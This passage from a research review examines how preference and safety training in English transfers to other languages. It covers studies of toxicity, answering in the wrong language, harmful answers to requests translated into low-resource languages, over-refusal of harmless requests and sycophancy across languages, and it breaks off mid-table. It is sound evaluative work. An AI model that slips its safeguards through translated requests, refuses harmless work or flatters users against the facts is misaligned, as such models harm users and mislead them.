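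More recent experiments on newer models also suggest that English alone is seldom the best choice, although they trained on tasks with checkable answers. In *English is Not All You Need*, Dhaliwal, Chaurasia and colleagues (2026) carried out 220 supervised fine-tuning runs on Qwen-3 and Gemma-3 models, using mathematics problems and API calls (instructions that operate software). Adding one other language to the English data raised accuracy in languages outside the mix by a median of 3.4 points on API calls and 1.6 on mathematics. English accuracy also rose, by 0.9 and 3.4 points respectively. However, the bilingual models trained on twice as many examples as the English-only ones, because each added language came with a full set. Dang and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the total number of examples fixed.

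*GRPO Beyond English* (2026) covers reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks in eleven languages, with separate models trained in each. English was often not the best source language. For two Qwen3 models, training in Bengali transferred best to Chinese. Training in Swahili still helped other languages, but noticeably less.

In the closest recent test with preference data, Zhang and colleagues also trained EuroLLM-9B on English pairs alone. Its scores on structured tasks rose by an average of 0.4 points across six other European languages, compared with 0.9 when the pairs were in the target language. Without Italian, which has only three datasets, English pairs gave the larger gain, 0.6 points compared with 0.3 for target-language pairs. Training on seven languages together raised scores by 0.2 to 0.5 points in Norwegian, Portuguese and Swedish, which were not in the data. The transfer is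 too small to show which source language is better.

### Online and offline training

RLOO's advantage over DPO was largest in unseen languages. After training on five languages, RLOO's win rate in unseen languages was 54.9%, compared with 43.3% for DPO. The largest such lead is given as 8.3 points in the paper's introduction, but it is 11.6 in the results table. Dang and colleagues conclude that online training transfers better.

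However, DPO trained Aya on responses written by Command and Command R+, while RLOO trained it on its own responses. In Zhang and colleagues' Danish comparison, where the offline pairs also came from the model being trained, online training did no better than offline. When they trained EuroLLM on pairs written by a smaller model, it gained an average of 0.2 points across seven languages, compared with 0.4 when it trained on its own pairs. These differences are small and come from a different kind of task, but they leave open whether RLOO transferred better because it was online or because Aya learned from its own responses.

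In the online RLOO run with 230,000 prompts, the model began to get worse after half a pass through the data, and Dang and colleagues had to use an earlier version. They suspect over-optimisation, since more languages and prompts create more cases where the reward model's scores are wrong.

### Toxicity in 17 languages

Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, used DPO to train six models on 24,576 English prompts, each with a harmless continuation to prefer and a toxic one to avoid. They then gave each model provocative openings in 17 languages and generated 25 continuations of 20 tokens for each opening. Perspective API, an automatic toxicity classifier, scored each continuation from 0 to 1, and scores above 0.5 counted as toxic.

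| Model | Openings with a toxic continuation, before | After | Average toxicity, before | After | Perplexity, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT 1.3B | 46.8% | 3.9% | 0.121 | 0.028 | 18.7 | 23.7 |
| BLOOM 1.7B | 45.6% | 6.3% | 0.122 | 0.033 | 18.6 | 25.4 |
| BLOOM 7.1B | 49.2% | 14.5% | 0.139 | 0.054 | 19.1 | 21.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 55.5% | 21.4% | 0.142 | 0.061 | 14.3 | 17.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.2% | 20.1% | 0.184 | 0.063 | 16.3 | 19.9 |
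| Aya 23 8B | 56.8% | 23.2% | 0.150 | 0.062 | 15.8 | 18.3 |

The fall from 46.8% to 3.9% for mGPT, the paper's headline result, is in the chance that at least one of 25 continuations is toxic. If every continuation carried the same risk, that would be a fall from about 2.5% to 0.16% per continuation. (The real figures are somewhat higher, because the risk is concentrated in some openings.)

The larger models improved less, probably because of how they were trained. Li and colleagues adjusted every parameter of mGPT and the small BLOOM, but for the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters they trained only small add-on matrices, with less than 2% as many parameters. When they trained the small BLOOM this way, it also stayed more toxic than when they adjusted every parameter.

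Perplexity measures how poorly a separate language model predicts a text, and a lower value usually means more fluent text. It rose in all six models, by 13% to 37%. Higher learning rates reduced toxicity more but also raised perplexity more. Part of the rise may not reflect a loss of fluency, since a polite continuation of an abusive opening is hard to predict however well it is written. Some models' continuations also became less varied. In Aya's, the proportion of distinct two-word sequences fell from 0.78 to 0.66. On knowledge and reasoning tests in four languages, the larger BLOOM scored about the same as before.

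In both experiments, the researchers trained Aya 23 8B with DPO on English alone. In one, its average toxicity across the 17 languages fell by 59%, while in the other, its helpfulness in unseen languages hardly changed. The datasets, training settings and measures all differed, so the comparison is rough. One plausible reason for the contrast is that a model may need new skills in Hindi to give better answers, but not to stop producing abuse. This cannot be the full explanation, because Li and colleagues note that earlier studies found little transfer for refusing malicious requests.

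All of these toxicity scores come from one classifier, Perspective API. It supports mainly widely used languages, so the experiment covers only high- and medium-resource languages and does not show what happens in a language such as Swahili. If the classifier misses some insults in Korean, it misses them both before and after training, so the remaining toxicity looks lower than it is. Li and colleagues also did not separately measure how much culture-specific toxicity fell.

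A later experiment with supervised fine-tuning was much less successful. In *Breaking mBad! Supervised Fine-tuning for Cross-Lingual Detoxification*, Beniwal, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained models on 300 neutral sentences in one language and measured toxicity in several, again with Perspective API. On one test set, the average toxicity of aya-expanse-8B before this training was 23.1 on a scale of 0 to 100. Training in Spanish lowered it by 10.4 points and in German by 9.3, but training in English raised it by 2.0 and in Hindi by 9.6.

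This result is weak evidence against transfer from English, because English training also raised toxicity in English, by 1.4 points, so there was no improvement to transfer. The method gives the model neutral sentences to imitate but no toxic ones to avoid, and it used only 300 examples. The result therefore does not contradict the DPO experiment, but it shows that English data will not reduce toxicity under every training method.

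### Why training in English affects other languages

Li and colleagues looked for the explanation in mGPT's feed-forward layers (also called MLP layers). Each of these layers contains thousands of neurons, and its output is a sum over them:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_j \phi(k_j \cdot x)\, v_j$$

Here $x$ is the model's internal state at the current token and $\phi$ is a fixed function. Neuron $j$ becomes active when $x$ matches its key vector $k_j$, and it then adds a multiple of its value vector $v_j$ to $x$, which makes certain next words more likely. If a neuron responds to hostile text in both English and Spanish, and makes insults more likely in both, then training that lowers its activation in English will also lower it in Spanish.

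To find such neurons, the researchers trained a simple classifier to recognise toxic English comments from mGPT's internal states. They then compared the classifier's direction with the value vectors of all 196,608 neurons and kept the 100 closest matches. Thirty-six of these were active on average while the model continued toxic English openings.

Many of the 36 neurons' value vectors promoted related words in several languages, such as sexual terms in English, Russian and Arabic. Although the researchers had selected the neurons using only English, they were also active on toxic openings in many other languages before training. After English DPO, their average activity was lower in every language.

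The strongest evidence comes from changing the neurons' activity directly. Lowering the activity of all 36 neurons, without any training, reduced average toxicity across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. Raising the activity of four neurons linked to sexual content made the model continue harmless prompts with obscene text in English, Chinese, French and Spanish.

These interventions show that the same neurons contribute to toxic text in many languages, but not how much of DPO's effect depends on them, because DPO also changes the rest of the network. A direct test would restore the 36 neurons in the trained model to their activity before DPO and check whether the toxicity returned.

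The selection was also fairly rough. The classifier was 94% accurate, but about 90% of the comments were harmless, so always answering "harmless" would have been nearly as accurate. For at least ten of the 36 neurons, the researchers could not identify any theme in the promoted words. And the whole neuron analysis is on mGPT, a small model by current standards, so larger models may store toxic concepts differently. (Research on refusal usually studies activation directions instead of single neurons.)

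### Predicting which languages benefit

This explanation also implies that transfer should be strongest for languages the model represents similarly to English. A neuron's activity depends on how well its key matches the model's internal state, so a Hindi insult activates the same neuron as its English translation only if the two produce similar states.

Li and colleagues measured this similarity with bilingual sentence retrieval. They took 200 toxic openings in English and their translations in another language, and recorded mGPT's internal state for each one. For each translation, they found the English opening with the most similar state and counted how often it was the correct match. Random guessing would be right 0.5% of the time. They repeated this at every layer and averaged the results.

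Languages with higher retrieval accuracy had larger reductions in toxicity. The correlation was 0.73 for mGPT, 0.59 and 0.66 for the two BLOOM models, and 0.78 for Llama 2. Retrieval accuracy therefore accounts for between 35% and 61% of the variation between languages (the squared correlations). A developer can use it to guess which languages will benefit before preference training, but will sometimes guess wrong.

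The correlation does not show that similar representations cause the transfer. In mGPT, Romance and Germanic languages such as Spanish and Dutch had the highest retrieval accuracy and the largest reductions in toxicity. Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech had the smallest reductions and also the least pretraining text. Czech uses the Latin alphabet and belongs to the same broad family as English, so its small reduction suggests that the amount of text matters as well as relatedness. Seventeen languages are too few to separate the effects of these two factors.

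### Answering in the wrong language

A model can also answer a Turkish question in English, which researchers call language confusion. *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (2024) measures it with the line-level pass rate, the share of responses in which every line is in the expected language. For Command R Base, a pretrained Cohere model, the average over 15 languages was 86.2%. After English preference tuning, it fell to 74.3%.

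Individual languages varied widely around the average. The pass rate fell from 95% to 54% in Arabic, from 92% to 51% in Turkish and from 81% to 46% in Hindi, but it rose from 74% to 95% in Italian. Supervised fine-tuning normally comes before preference training, so the preference data may not be responsible for all of the change. With five worked examples in the prompt, the pretrained model had a pass rate of 99.0%, so it was able to write in the right languages.

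The same problem appears in other developers' finished models. On the same benchmark, *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (2025) found that Llama3-8B, which had no multilingual instruction tuning, often switched languages mid-response, usually to English.

Language confusion could account for some of Dang and colleagues' results. Their instructions to GPT-4 Turbo list the first requirement of a good answer as being in the requested language. If English-only training made Aya wrongly answer in English more often, it would have lost comparisons even where the content of its answers had improved. Training in more languages would then have helped simply by correcting the language of the answers. A separate count of wrong-language answers would show how much of the gain from extra languages came from this correction.

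A model's ability to keep to the user's language can also fail to transfer. In *GRPO Beyond English*, some models consistently reasoned in the prompt's language when they had trained in it, but sometimes switched to their training language when the prompt was in an unseen language.

Preference training can also reduce language confusion if the preference pairs target it. *Controlling Language Confusion in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) used ORPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model, to train models to prefer single-language responses over mixed ones. This reduced confusion without lowering performance on a Korean question-answering test. *TLPO* (2026), however, reports that DPO and ORPO corrected the problem less fully than supervised fine-tuning, which reached a pass rate of 99.14% but lost the most accuracy on other tasks. The paper's own method, which adjusts individual tokens instead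 of whole responses, reached 99.19% and kept accuracy close to the original model's.

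## Refusal of harmful requests outside the training language

A model with no preference training in Hausa can reliably decline harmful requests in Hausa only if what it learned about such requests in other languages transfers. Early audits found that this transfer often failed in chat models. Later results are better, but most come from languages with much more text than Hausa.

### The first audits

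*All Languages Matter* (2023) tested four chat models in ten languages and found that all four gave unsafe answers more often in every other language than in English. In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (2024), Deng, Zhang and colleagues found that models were about three times as likely to produce harmful content in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones, even when users were not trying to bypass the safeguards.

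Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*, examined GPT-4 more closely. They machine-translated harmful English requests into nine high-resource and nine low-resource languages, and translated the answers back. GPT-4, acting as the judge, sorted the answers into harmful ones ($H$), refusals ($R$) and irrelevant ones ($I$). From these counts they computed two rates:

$$\text{harmful rate} = \frac{H}{H+R}, \qquad \text{following rate} = 1 - \frac{I}{H+R+I}$$

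The harmful rate was 0% to 2% in the high-resource languages and 25% to 38% in the low-resource ones. The instruction-following rate was at least 98% in the high-resource languages and 65% to 82% in the low-resource ones.

The harmful rate leaves out irrelevant answers, which makes a difference in rare languages. In Igbo, the harmful rate was 38% and the following rate was 72%, so out of 100 requests GPT-4 gave about 28 irrelevant answers, 27 harmful ones and 45 refusals. Ivanova's definition of compliance, which covers everything except a refusal, would count both the irrelevant and the harmful answers and give a rate of 55%.

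### Safety training in the rare languages themselves

Shen and colleagues tried to close this gap by adding safety data in low-resource languages. They used the base version of Llama 2 7B, which had no safety training. They translated HH-RLHF, Anthropic's English dataset of preferences between answers, into four other high-resource languages (Chinese, French, Portuguese and Spanish) and five low-resource ones (Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Mongolian and Urdu). They then trained the model on all ten languages together, with supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. The last row of the table shows Llama-2-chat, Meta's safety-trained version.

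| Model | Harmful rate, high-resource | Harmful rate, low-resource | Following rate, high-resource | Following rate, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 77.4% | 80.4% | 33.0% | 24.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 57.4% | 70.6% | 37.8% | 28.2% |
| Reinforcement learning added | 66.0% | 78.0% | 33.8% | 23.6% |
| Llama-2-chat | 35.6% | 57.0% | 90.8% | 36.8% |

Shen and colleagues report that harmful output from Llama-2-chat dropped by about 45 percentage points in high-resource languages and 20 in low-resource ones, although the rates in their table give drops of 41.8 and 23.4 points. Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, wrongly credits the 45 and 20 figures to Deng and colleagues and gives them as percentages. Meta did not disclose the languages of its safety data, so this part of Shen and colleagues' study is an audit. In their controlled runs, supervised fine-tuning lowered the harmful rate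 by 20.0 points in high-resource languages and 9.8 in low-resource ones. After reinforcement learning, the total reductions were only 11.4 and 2.4 points.

Multiplying the average rates gives a rough estimate of how Llama-2-chat responded to harmful requests. Out of 100 such requests in low-resource languages, the model declined about 16, gave a harmful answer to 21 and gave an irrelevant answer to 63. Out of 100 in high-resource languages, it declined about 58 and gave a harmful answer to 32. It gave fewer harmful answers in low-resource languages only because so many of its answers were irrelevant.

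Every language had the same amount of safety data in the controlled runs, so a shortage of that data cannot explain the gap. Shen and colleagues attribute it to the small amount of pretraining text in low-resource languages. Their reward model's results support this explanation, since it ranked the better answer higher in 63.3% of pairs in high-resource languages but in only 49.4% in low-resource ones. Reinforcement learning therefore had no useful signal in the low-resource languages. Supervised fine-tuning on data from a single low-resource language did not help either.

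Their other evidence is weaker. They repeated the fine-tuning on ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with further multilingual pretraining, and the harmful rate was 2.4 points lower in both low-resource and high-resource languages, so the gap between them stayed at 13.2 points.

### Relearning refusal in twelve European languages

Refusal training in English can work much better in languages a model knows well. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) started with versions of Llama 3.1 from which other developers had removed refusal by suppressing an activation direction. They retrained these models with DPO, using 2,889 pairs per language, each with a preferred refusal and a rejected harmful answer. The test set had 1,400 other requests per language, covering 14 kinds of harm. Two safety classifiers labelled the answers, and GPT-4o-mini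 resolved their disagreements.

The table gives average unsafe-answer rates. The high-resource group is English, French, German, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish. The low-resource group is Czech, Latvian, Lithuanian, Polish, Slovak and Slovenian, all of which have far more web text than Hausa or Igbo.

| Training data | 8B, high-resource | 8B, low-resource | 70B, high-resource | 70B, low-resource |
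|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (refusal removed) | 59.8% | 59.0% | 67.2% | 68.7% |
| English only | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| Six high-resource languages | 2.6% | 3.9% | 0.6% | 5.2% |
| All except English | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.9% |
| All twelve | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Meta's original model | 2.0% | 18.5% | 1.6% | 4.4% |

The paper concludes that training in English alone does not ensure safety in other languages. For example, after English-only training, the 70B model still answered 19.8% of harmful requests in Slovenian and 13.5% in Slovak. But both rates were above 70% before training, so the English pairs had eliminated most of the harmful responses.

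For the 70B model, training on all twelve languages was clearly best. The paper claims the same for the 8B model, but its table contradicts this. Across all languages, the 8B model's rate was 3.5% after training on all twelve and 2.5% after training on English alone. The twelve-language set also has twelve times as many pairs as the English one, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of more languages from the effect of more data.

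Part of the 8B model's good result may come from answering in the wrong language. After English-only training, the share of its answers in the user's language fell by nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. Any English refusals among the other answers counted as safe, although some users could not have read them. Krasnodębska and colleagues report that forcing the 8B model to answer in the user's language can make it less safe. The 70B model nearly always answered in the right language, so its figures are a better guide to transfer.

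The researchers also trained the 8B model on each language separately. Training on English gave the lowest average unsafe-answer rate across the twelve languages, at 2.5%, followed by French at 3.5%. Latvian gave the highest, at 20.8%. Transfer from English to Latvian was also stronger than the reverse. English training reduced the Latvian rate from 53.9% to 6.2%, while Latvian training reduced the English rate from 74.7% to 35.0%.

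The paper reports that safety transfers better between related languages, such as Polish and Czech, but English training gave a lower rate in Czech (2.4%) than Polish training did (5.6%). In seven of the eleven other languages, English training also gave a lower rate than training in that language did, though here too the English-trained model may have benefited from switching languages.

These results probably overstate what English data could teach a model that had never learned to refuse. Suppressing an activation direction leaves most of the network unchanged, including much of what it learned from Meta's safety training, so the English pairs may have restored an old behaviour in many languages at once. Shen and colleagues started from a base model, which is a harder test. The European test requests also came from the same generator as the training requests. However, harmful output on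 two separate toxicity benchmarks fell from roughly 20% to below 5% in every set-up.

Retraining had little effect on general knowledge. On Global MMLU, a multiple-choice test in many languages, the 8B model's average score was 52.4% before retraining and between 52.0% and 52.4% afterwards. The 70B model's score fell from 73.0% to between 72.7% and 72.9%. Losses were larger on 50 everyday writing tasks per language, scored by a model judge, especially in the low-resource languages. The 8B model became less fluent and less correct, while the 70B model usually became more fluent but less correct. The evaluation did not test for over-refusal, which is an important omission because every preferred answer in the training data was a refusal, and this could teach a model to decline harmless requests as well.

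### What safety training costs in each language

Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, looked at this other side of safety training. They compared four released models with versions from which other developers had removed refusal. For a language $L$, they defined

$$\text{gain}_L = U_L(\text{unaligned}) - U_L(\text{aligned}), \qquad \text{cost}_L = P(\text{unaligned} \succ \text{aligned} \mid L)$$

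where $U_L$ is the unsafe-answer rate. The safety gain measures how far safety training lowers that rate. The safety cost is how often a judge finds the unaligned model's answer more helpful, on harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (which means stopping a program). These comparisons can detect a loss even when neither model refuses, for example when the aligned model leaves out useful detail.

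The table compares English with the average of Arabic, Chinese, Korean, Thai and Vietnamese.

| Model | Unsafe-answer rate after alignment, English | Other five | Safety gain in points, English | Other five | Safety cost, English | Other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 5.4% | 6.7% | 78.4 | 77.2 | 17.5% | 36.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 6.7% | 5.2% | 59.4 | 59.2 | 28.4% | 39.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.9% | 13.1% | 22.5 | 20.1 | 50.1% | 50.7% |
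| Qwen3-32B | 6.7% | 7.0% | 72.1 | 69.5 | 57.4% | 47.1% |

The paper concludes that safety consistently has a larger downside for non-English users. The downside was larger than in English in 13 of the 20 model-language combinations, but ten of those 13 come from Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5. Llama-3.3 shows almost no average difference, and for Qwen3 the downside was smaller in all five languages. Yoon and colleagues attribute Qwen3's result to safety training that takes effect less often outside English.

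The safety gain from alignment was also smaller than in English in 14 of the 20 combinations, but by more than five points in only two, both in Korean. A smaller gain does not always mean worse protection, because the gain also depends on how unsafe the model was before alignment. For example, Qwen2.5 had a smaller gain in Thai than in English, but after alignment it gave unsafe answers to only 3.2% of Thai requests, compared with 6.7% of English ones. The paper's text places most of the languages in a "double penalty zone" of higher cost and smaller gain, but by its figures only nine of the 20 combinations belong there.

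A cost of 50% would mean that the judge had no overall preference between the two models, so at Gemma's cost of 36.8% outside English, the judge still preferred the aligned model, but by a smaller margin than in English. The larger margin in English may partly reflect answer length. With refusal removed, Gemma's English answers were typically 29% shorter than the aligned model's, while in the other languages the lengths were about equal. When Yoon and colleagues compared only answers of similar length, Gemma's difference from English fell from 19.3 points to 13.3.

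In a further check with ordinary requests that do not sound dangerous, the difference fell to 6.2 points for Gemma and disappeared for Qwen2.5. Most of the difference is therefore specific to requests near the boundary of what the models refuse.

To avoid relying on models with refusal removed, the researchers also trained two versions of Qwen3-8B-Base. Both were trained on the same 60,000 multilingual instructions, but one was also given 20,000 more ordinary examples and the other 20,000 English safety examples. The safety cost was 57.9% in English but averaged 41.6% in Arabic, Chinese, Thai and Vietnamese, so the English safety data made answers to borderline requests less helpful only in English. The experiment measured only this cost, so it does not show whether the protection was also limited to English.

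### West African languages and the newest models

Few current audits cover languages as rare as those in Shen and colleagues' study. In January 2026, Faruna tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with 14 harmful requests in each of four West African languages. The model refused about 90% of the requests in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala, which has around two million speakers. The order roughly follows the amount of online text in each language.

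The design makes these figures hard to interpret. The English requests were direct, while those in the other languages had a fictional, historical or cultural framing, so the drop could come from the framing as much as from the language. With only 14 requests, a refusal rate near 35% also has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 16% to 61%.

The automatic scoring is an even bigger problem because it can count refusals written in Yoruba as compliance. It treats an answer as a refusal only if it contains an English phrase such as "I cannot" or has fewer than 20 words. If the model refused 90% of the requests but wrote half of those refusals in Yoruba, each at least 20 words long, its measured refusal rate would be 45%. The benchmark therefore does not establish that Gemini protects Yoruba speakers less well, though the four harmful answers Faruna describes show that Gemini sometimes fails to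 protect them.

Searching for English refusal phrases can cause the opposite error when a model refuses in English. In Krasnodębska and colleagues' audit of open models, gpt-oss-20B gave unsafe answers at most 2% of the time in each of the twelve languages, but it almost always declined with the same English sentence, so such a search would give it an excellent score in any language.

Developers' headline safety results combine many kinds of request, so they are a poor guide to how a model behaves in rare languages. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that the model handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and declines fewer harmless ones. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports a high rate of harmless answers to harmful requests and one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. If 1% of test requests were in Hausa and a model answered every one harmfully,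 the overall unsafe-answer rate would rise by at most one percentage point. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions, in its section on alignment, that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

### Why reduced toxicity seemed to transfer better

Li and colleagues reduced toxicity in all 17 languages they tested by using DPO in English, whereas Shen and colleagues could hardly teach a model to refuse in Hausa or Igbo even with data in those languages. Besides training different behaviours, the two experiments differed in the choice of languages, the need to understand a request, the quality of translation and the judge, each of which could explain part of the contrast.

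The difference between the toxicity and refusal results probably comes mostly from the languages tested. Li and colleagues tested only high- and medium-resource languages, and refusal also transfers to languages of that kind. When Shen and colleagues fine-tuned on a single high-resource language, the rate of harmful answers fell in other high-resource languages. In the European experiment, English-only training reduced the 70B model's unsafe answers by 92% on average. Li and colleagues did not test Hausa or Igbo, where toxicity might not fall either.

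Refusal fails in the rarest languages perhaps because a model has to recognise what a request is for before it can decline it, whereas it can avoid insults by making certain words less likely. *All Languages Matter* gives some evidence that general ability in a language helps. Llama-2-Chat was less safe than Vicuna, another chat model, in English but safer in the other languages, which the paper attributes to Llama 2 being a stronger base model than the original LLaMA behind Vicuna.

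But poor understanding cannot be the only cause. In Shen and colleagues' nine low-resource languages, GPT-4 gave harmful, on-topic answers to between 18% and 27% of all requests, so it understood those requests well enough to answer them. The harmful rate also did not rise as understanding fell, and its correlation with the following rate across the nine languages was only 0.05. Kamba had the lowest following rate, at 65%, but its harmful rate of 28% was slightly below average. Nine languages are too few to rule out a relationship, but these figures suggest that a model can understand a request in a low-resource language without connecting it to refusal.

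Translation errors probably made the gap look larger than it was. Shen and colleagues used the same fairly small translation model, NLLB-1.3B, for the requests, the answers and the training data. If it garbled a refusal when translating it back into English, the judge could have counted the answer as irrelevant, which would raise the harmful rate. If half of the 28 irrelevant answers in Igbo were really refusals, the harmful rate would be 31% instead of 38%, still far above the 0% to 2% in high-resource languages. Bad translations of the training data could have had a larger effect, since they might explain why the reward model performed no better than chance. The European dataset largely avoided this problem because models wrote the requests directly in each language, but those languages are also better represented in pretraining.

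The studies also used different judges. Perspective API scored toxicity directly in languages it supports, while GPT-4 judged the answers in Shen and colleagues' study from English translations. The classifiers in the European study make mistakes too. A researcher read English translations of 100 German answers that at least one classifier had labelled unsafe, and found only 57 clearly dangerous. Such errors affect every measured rate, but they are unlikely to have produced a gap as large as the one Shen and colleagues found for GPT-4.

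Researchers could test whether a model fails to refuse harmful requests in Hausa because it does not understand them. They could ask it, in Hausa, to label requests as harmful or harmless, and then send it the same requests to answer. If it labelled them correctly but still answered the harmful ones, it would need training that links its understanding to refusal. If it could not label them correctly, more safety data would probably help little until the model had learned more Hausa.

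## Sycophancy and the assistant's character across languages

Preference training also shapes habits that are harder to spot than a refusal, such as sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right. For example, a sycophantic model may drop a correct answer because the user objects.

Sycophancy differs from refusal in that preference training can cause it, because people often rate agreeable answers highly. Developers have since added training to reduce it. Models should be less sycophantic in other languages than in English if the habit transfers poorly from English, and more sycophantic if the later correction transfers poorly. Four audits from 2026 include examples of both patterns.

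### Agreement with users' opinions

In *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs*, Aldahlawi, Rahman and Ahmad (2026) asked three older commercial models for their stance on 353 opinions about climate change, abortion, feminism and atheism. GPT-4o mini agreed with 45% of the opinions in Arabic and 18% in English, Gemini 1.5 Flash with 36% and 11%, and Claude 3.5 Haiku with 21% and 3%. But GPT and Gemini agreed even less often in Portuguese than in English, so agreement does not simply rise as the amount of web text in a language falls.

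These counts are a loose measure of sycophancy. The prompts attributed each opinion to a friend of the user, and the researchers did not check whether the models would also have agreed with the opposite opinion. A model's agreement that climate change is serious, for example, might not depend on what the friend thinks.

Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, tested six open models in 38 languages, with 4,950 prompts per language. Each prompt came with two fixed replies, one agreeing with the user and one not. In one example, a user on an all-meat diet suggests that plants are mostly toxic. One reply agrees, and the other explains why most scientists recommend eating plants. The researchers did not have the model write anything. They took the logarithm of the probability that the model gave each reply $y$ after the prompt $x$, and divided it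 by the reply's length in tokens, $N$, so that longer replies were not at a disadvantage:

$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{\log P(y \mid x)}{N}$$

The sycophancy rate is the share of prompts for which the agreeing reply has the higher score.

| Model | 19 high-resource languages | 14 low-resource languages | 5 rarest languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
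| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

The groups follow a published classification that differs from the Common Crawl tiers, so Hindi, for example, counts as low-resource here. The rarest group is Assamese, Burmese, Khmer, Lao and Odia. Shah and colleagues describe these languages as almost absent from the usual fine-tuning data, but they did not have each model's training mix.

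Every model had its highest rate in the rarest languages. Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M, which specialises in Indian languages, had almost no gap between the first two groups. Shah and colleagues attribute this to training aimed at the low-resource languages, most of which are South Asian.

They also argue that their measure separates sycophancy from fluency, because the model does not have to write. But it still has to understand the replies. A model choosing at random would have a sycophancy rate of 50%, and four of the six rates in the last column are between 45% and 57%. The increase may therefore mean that the models could no longer tell the replies apart, not that they had become more sycophantic. Random choice cannot explain why some models exceeded 70% on dangerous topics in languages such as Khmer and Lao. But in the paper's printed examples, the agreeing reply repeats more of the user's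 words, and repeated words are easier to predict.

The gap between high-resource languages and the rarest ones was about as large for dangerous topics (22 points on average) as for neutral ones (20 points). Shah and colleagues conclude that alignment gives no extra protection on dangerous topics in rare languages, but equal gaps do not show this. If a model agreed 10 points less often on dangerous topics than on neutral ones in Spanish, equal gaps would mean that the same 10-point difference remained in Khmer.

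### Tokens per word

Shah and colleagues suggest that part of the cause is the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, the words and word fragments a model reads. Tokenizers usually have many whole-word tokens for common languages but break words in rare languages into fragments, which gives those languages higher fertility (the average number of tokens per word). If fragments give the model a poorer representation of what a sentence means, the behaviour it learned in alignment training may not take effect.

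In general-purpose models such as Mistral and Qwen, sycophancy rates were higher in languages with higher fertility, meaning the tokenizer splits each word into more tokens on average. The link was much weaker in Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M, whose tokenizers handle Indian scripts efficiently. The paper calls this causal evidence, but those two models were also trained more on Indian languages, which could explain their low rates equally well. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to train models on the same data with different tokenizers.

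The fertility measure is also flawed because it treats the text between two spaces as one word, and Burmese, Khmer and Lao do not normally put spaces between words. Their fertility therefore looks higher than it is. The same is true of Chinese, Japanese and Thai, which are in the high-resource group, so the flaw could have strengthened or weakened the correlation.

The researchers also included language family and script in a regression based on resource level, but this analysis adds little. For Mistral, the share of variation explained rose from 67% to 88%. It was bound to rise because 13 of the study's 18 scripts belong to only one language each, and a regression can fit such languages exactly.

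The study does not show what alignment training did in any language. Several of the models have public pretrained versions, so researchers could run the same test on those and compare the results with the finished versions. If alignment training had lowered the rate in English but not in Khmer, that would be evidence of poor transfer.

### Translation and tone in Hindi

A difference between languages can also come from the wording of the prompts. Sattigeri (2026), in *Extending Beacon to Hindi*, gave four open models 50 prompts in English and 50 matching ones in Hindi, adapted to sound natural to Indian readers. The models chose the agreeing reply in 0% to 8% of cases in English and 16% to 22% in Hindi, and the gap for each model was between 12 and 16 points. (The 21.7% reported for Llama 3 is not a possible share of 50 prompts. The counts by category give 20%, which makes its gap 12 points.)

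Sattigeri also tested a literal Hindi translation on one model, Qwen 2.5-Coder-7B. The model chose the agreeing reply for none of the English prompts, one of the literal translations and eight of the adapted prompts. Adaptation therefore accounted for 14 percentage points (95% interval 4 to 26) of the 16-point increase from the English to the adapted prompts, and the change of language accounted for the other two.

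Sattigeri attributes most of the gap to cultural adaptation, but in the printed examples the adaptation is mostly a change of tone, such as replacing a casual "I think" with a more formal "I believe". The main comparison is therefore between fairly casual English and more formal Hindi. Testing a formal English version of the prompts would show whether the same change of tone makes the model more agreeable in English too.

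Some items are also weak. In one, a user correctly says that India has 28 states, and the supposedly sycophantic reply is that it has only 28. The literal and adapted versions of that prompt are identical, so the item cannot measure the effect of adaptation.

Literal translation had only a small effect, but Shah and colleagues found that Qwen 2.5 7B was 16 points more sycophantic in low-resource languages, including Hindi, than in high-resource ones. The results don't firmly contradict each other, because they come from different versions of Qwen and one rests on 50 prompts. The contrast does show that auditors need to control the tone of their prompts before they attribute a gap between languages to alignment.

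### Giving in and not knowing

A model may give in to a user because it is too deferential, or because it did not know the answer in that language. Pokharel and Agrawal (2026), in *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs*, tried to separate these causes. They asked three models 200 multiple-choice questions in each of six high-resource languages and then objected to the answers. The objections took four forms, such as a flat statement that the answer was wrong or a claim that most people disagreed, and none suggested a different answer.

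The table shows the outcomes, averaged over the two question sets.

| Model | Correct, kept | Correct, changed | Wrong, changed | Wrong, kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
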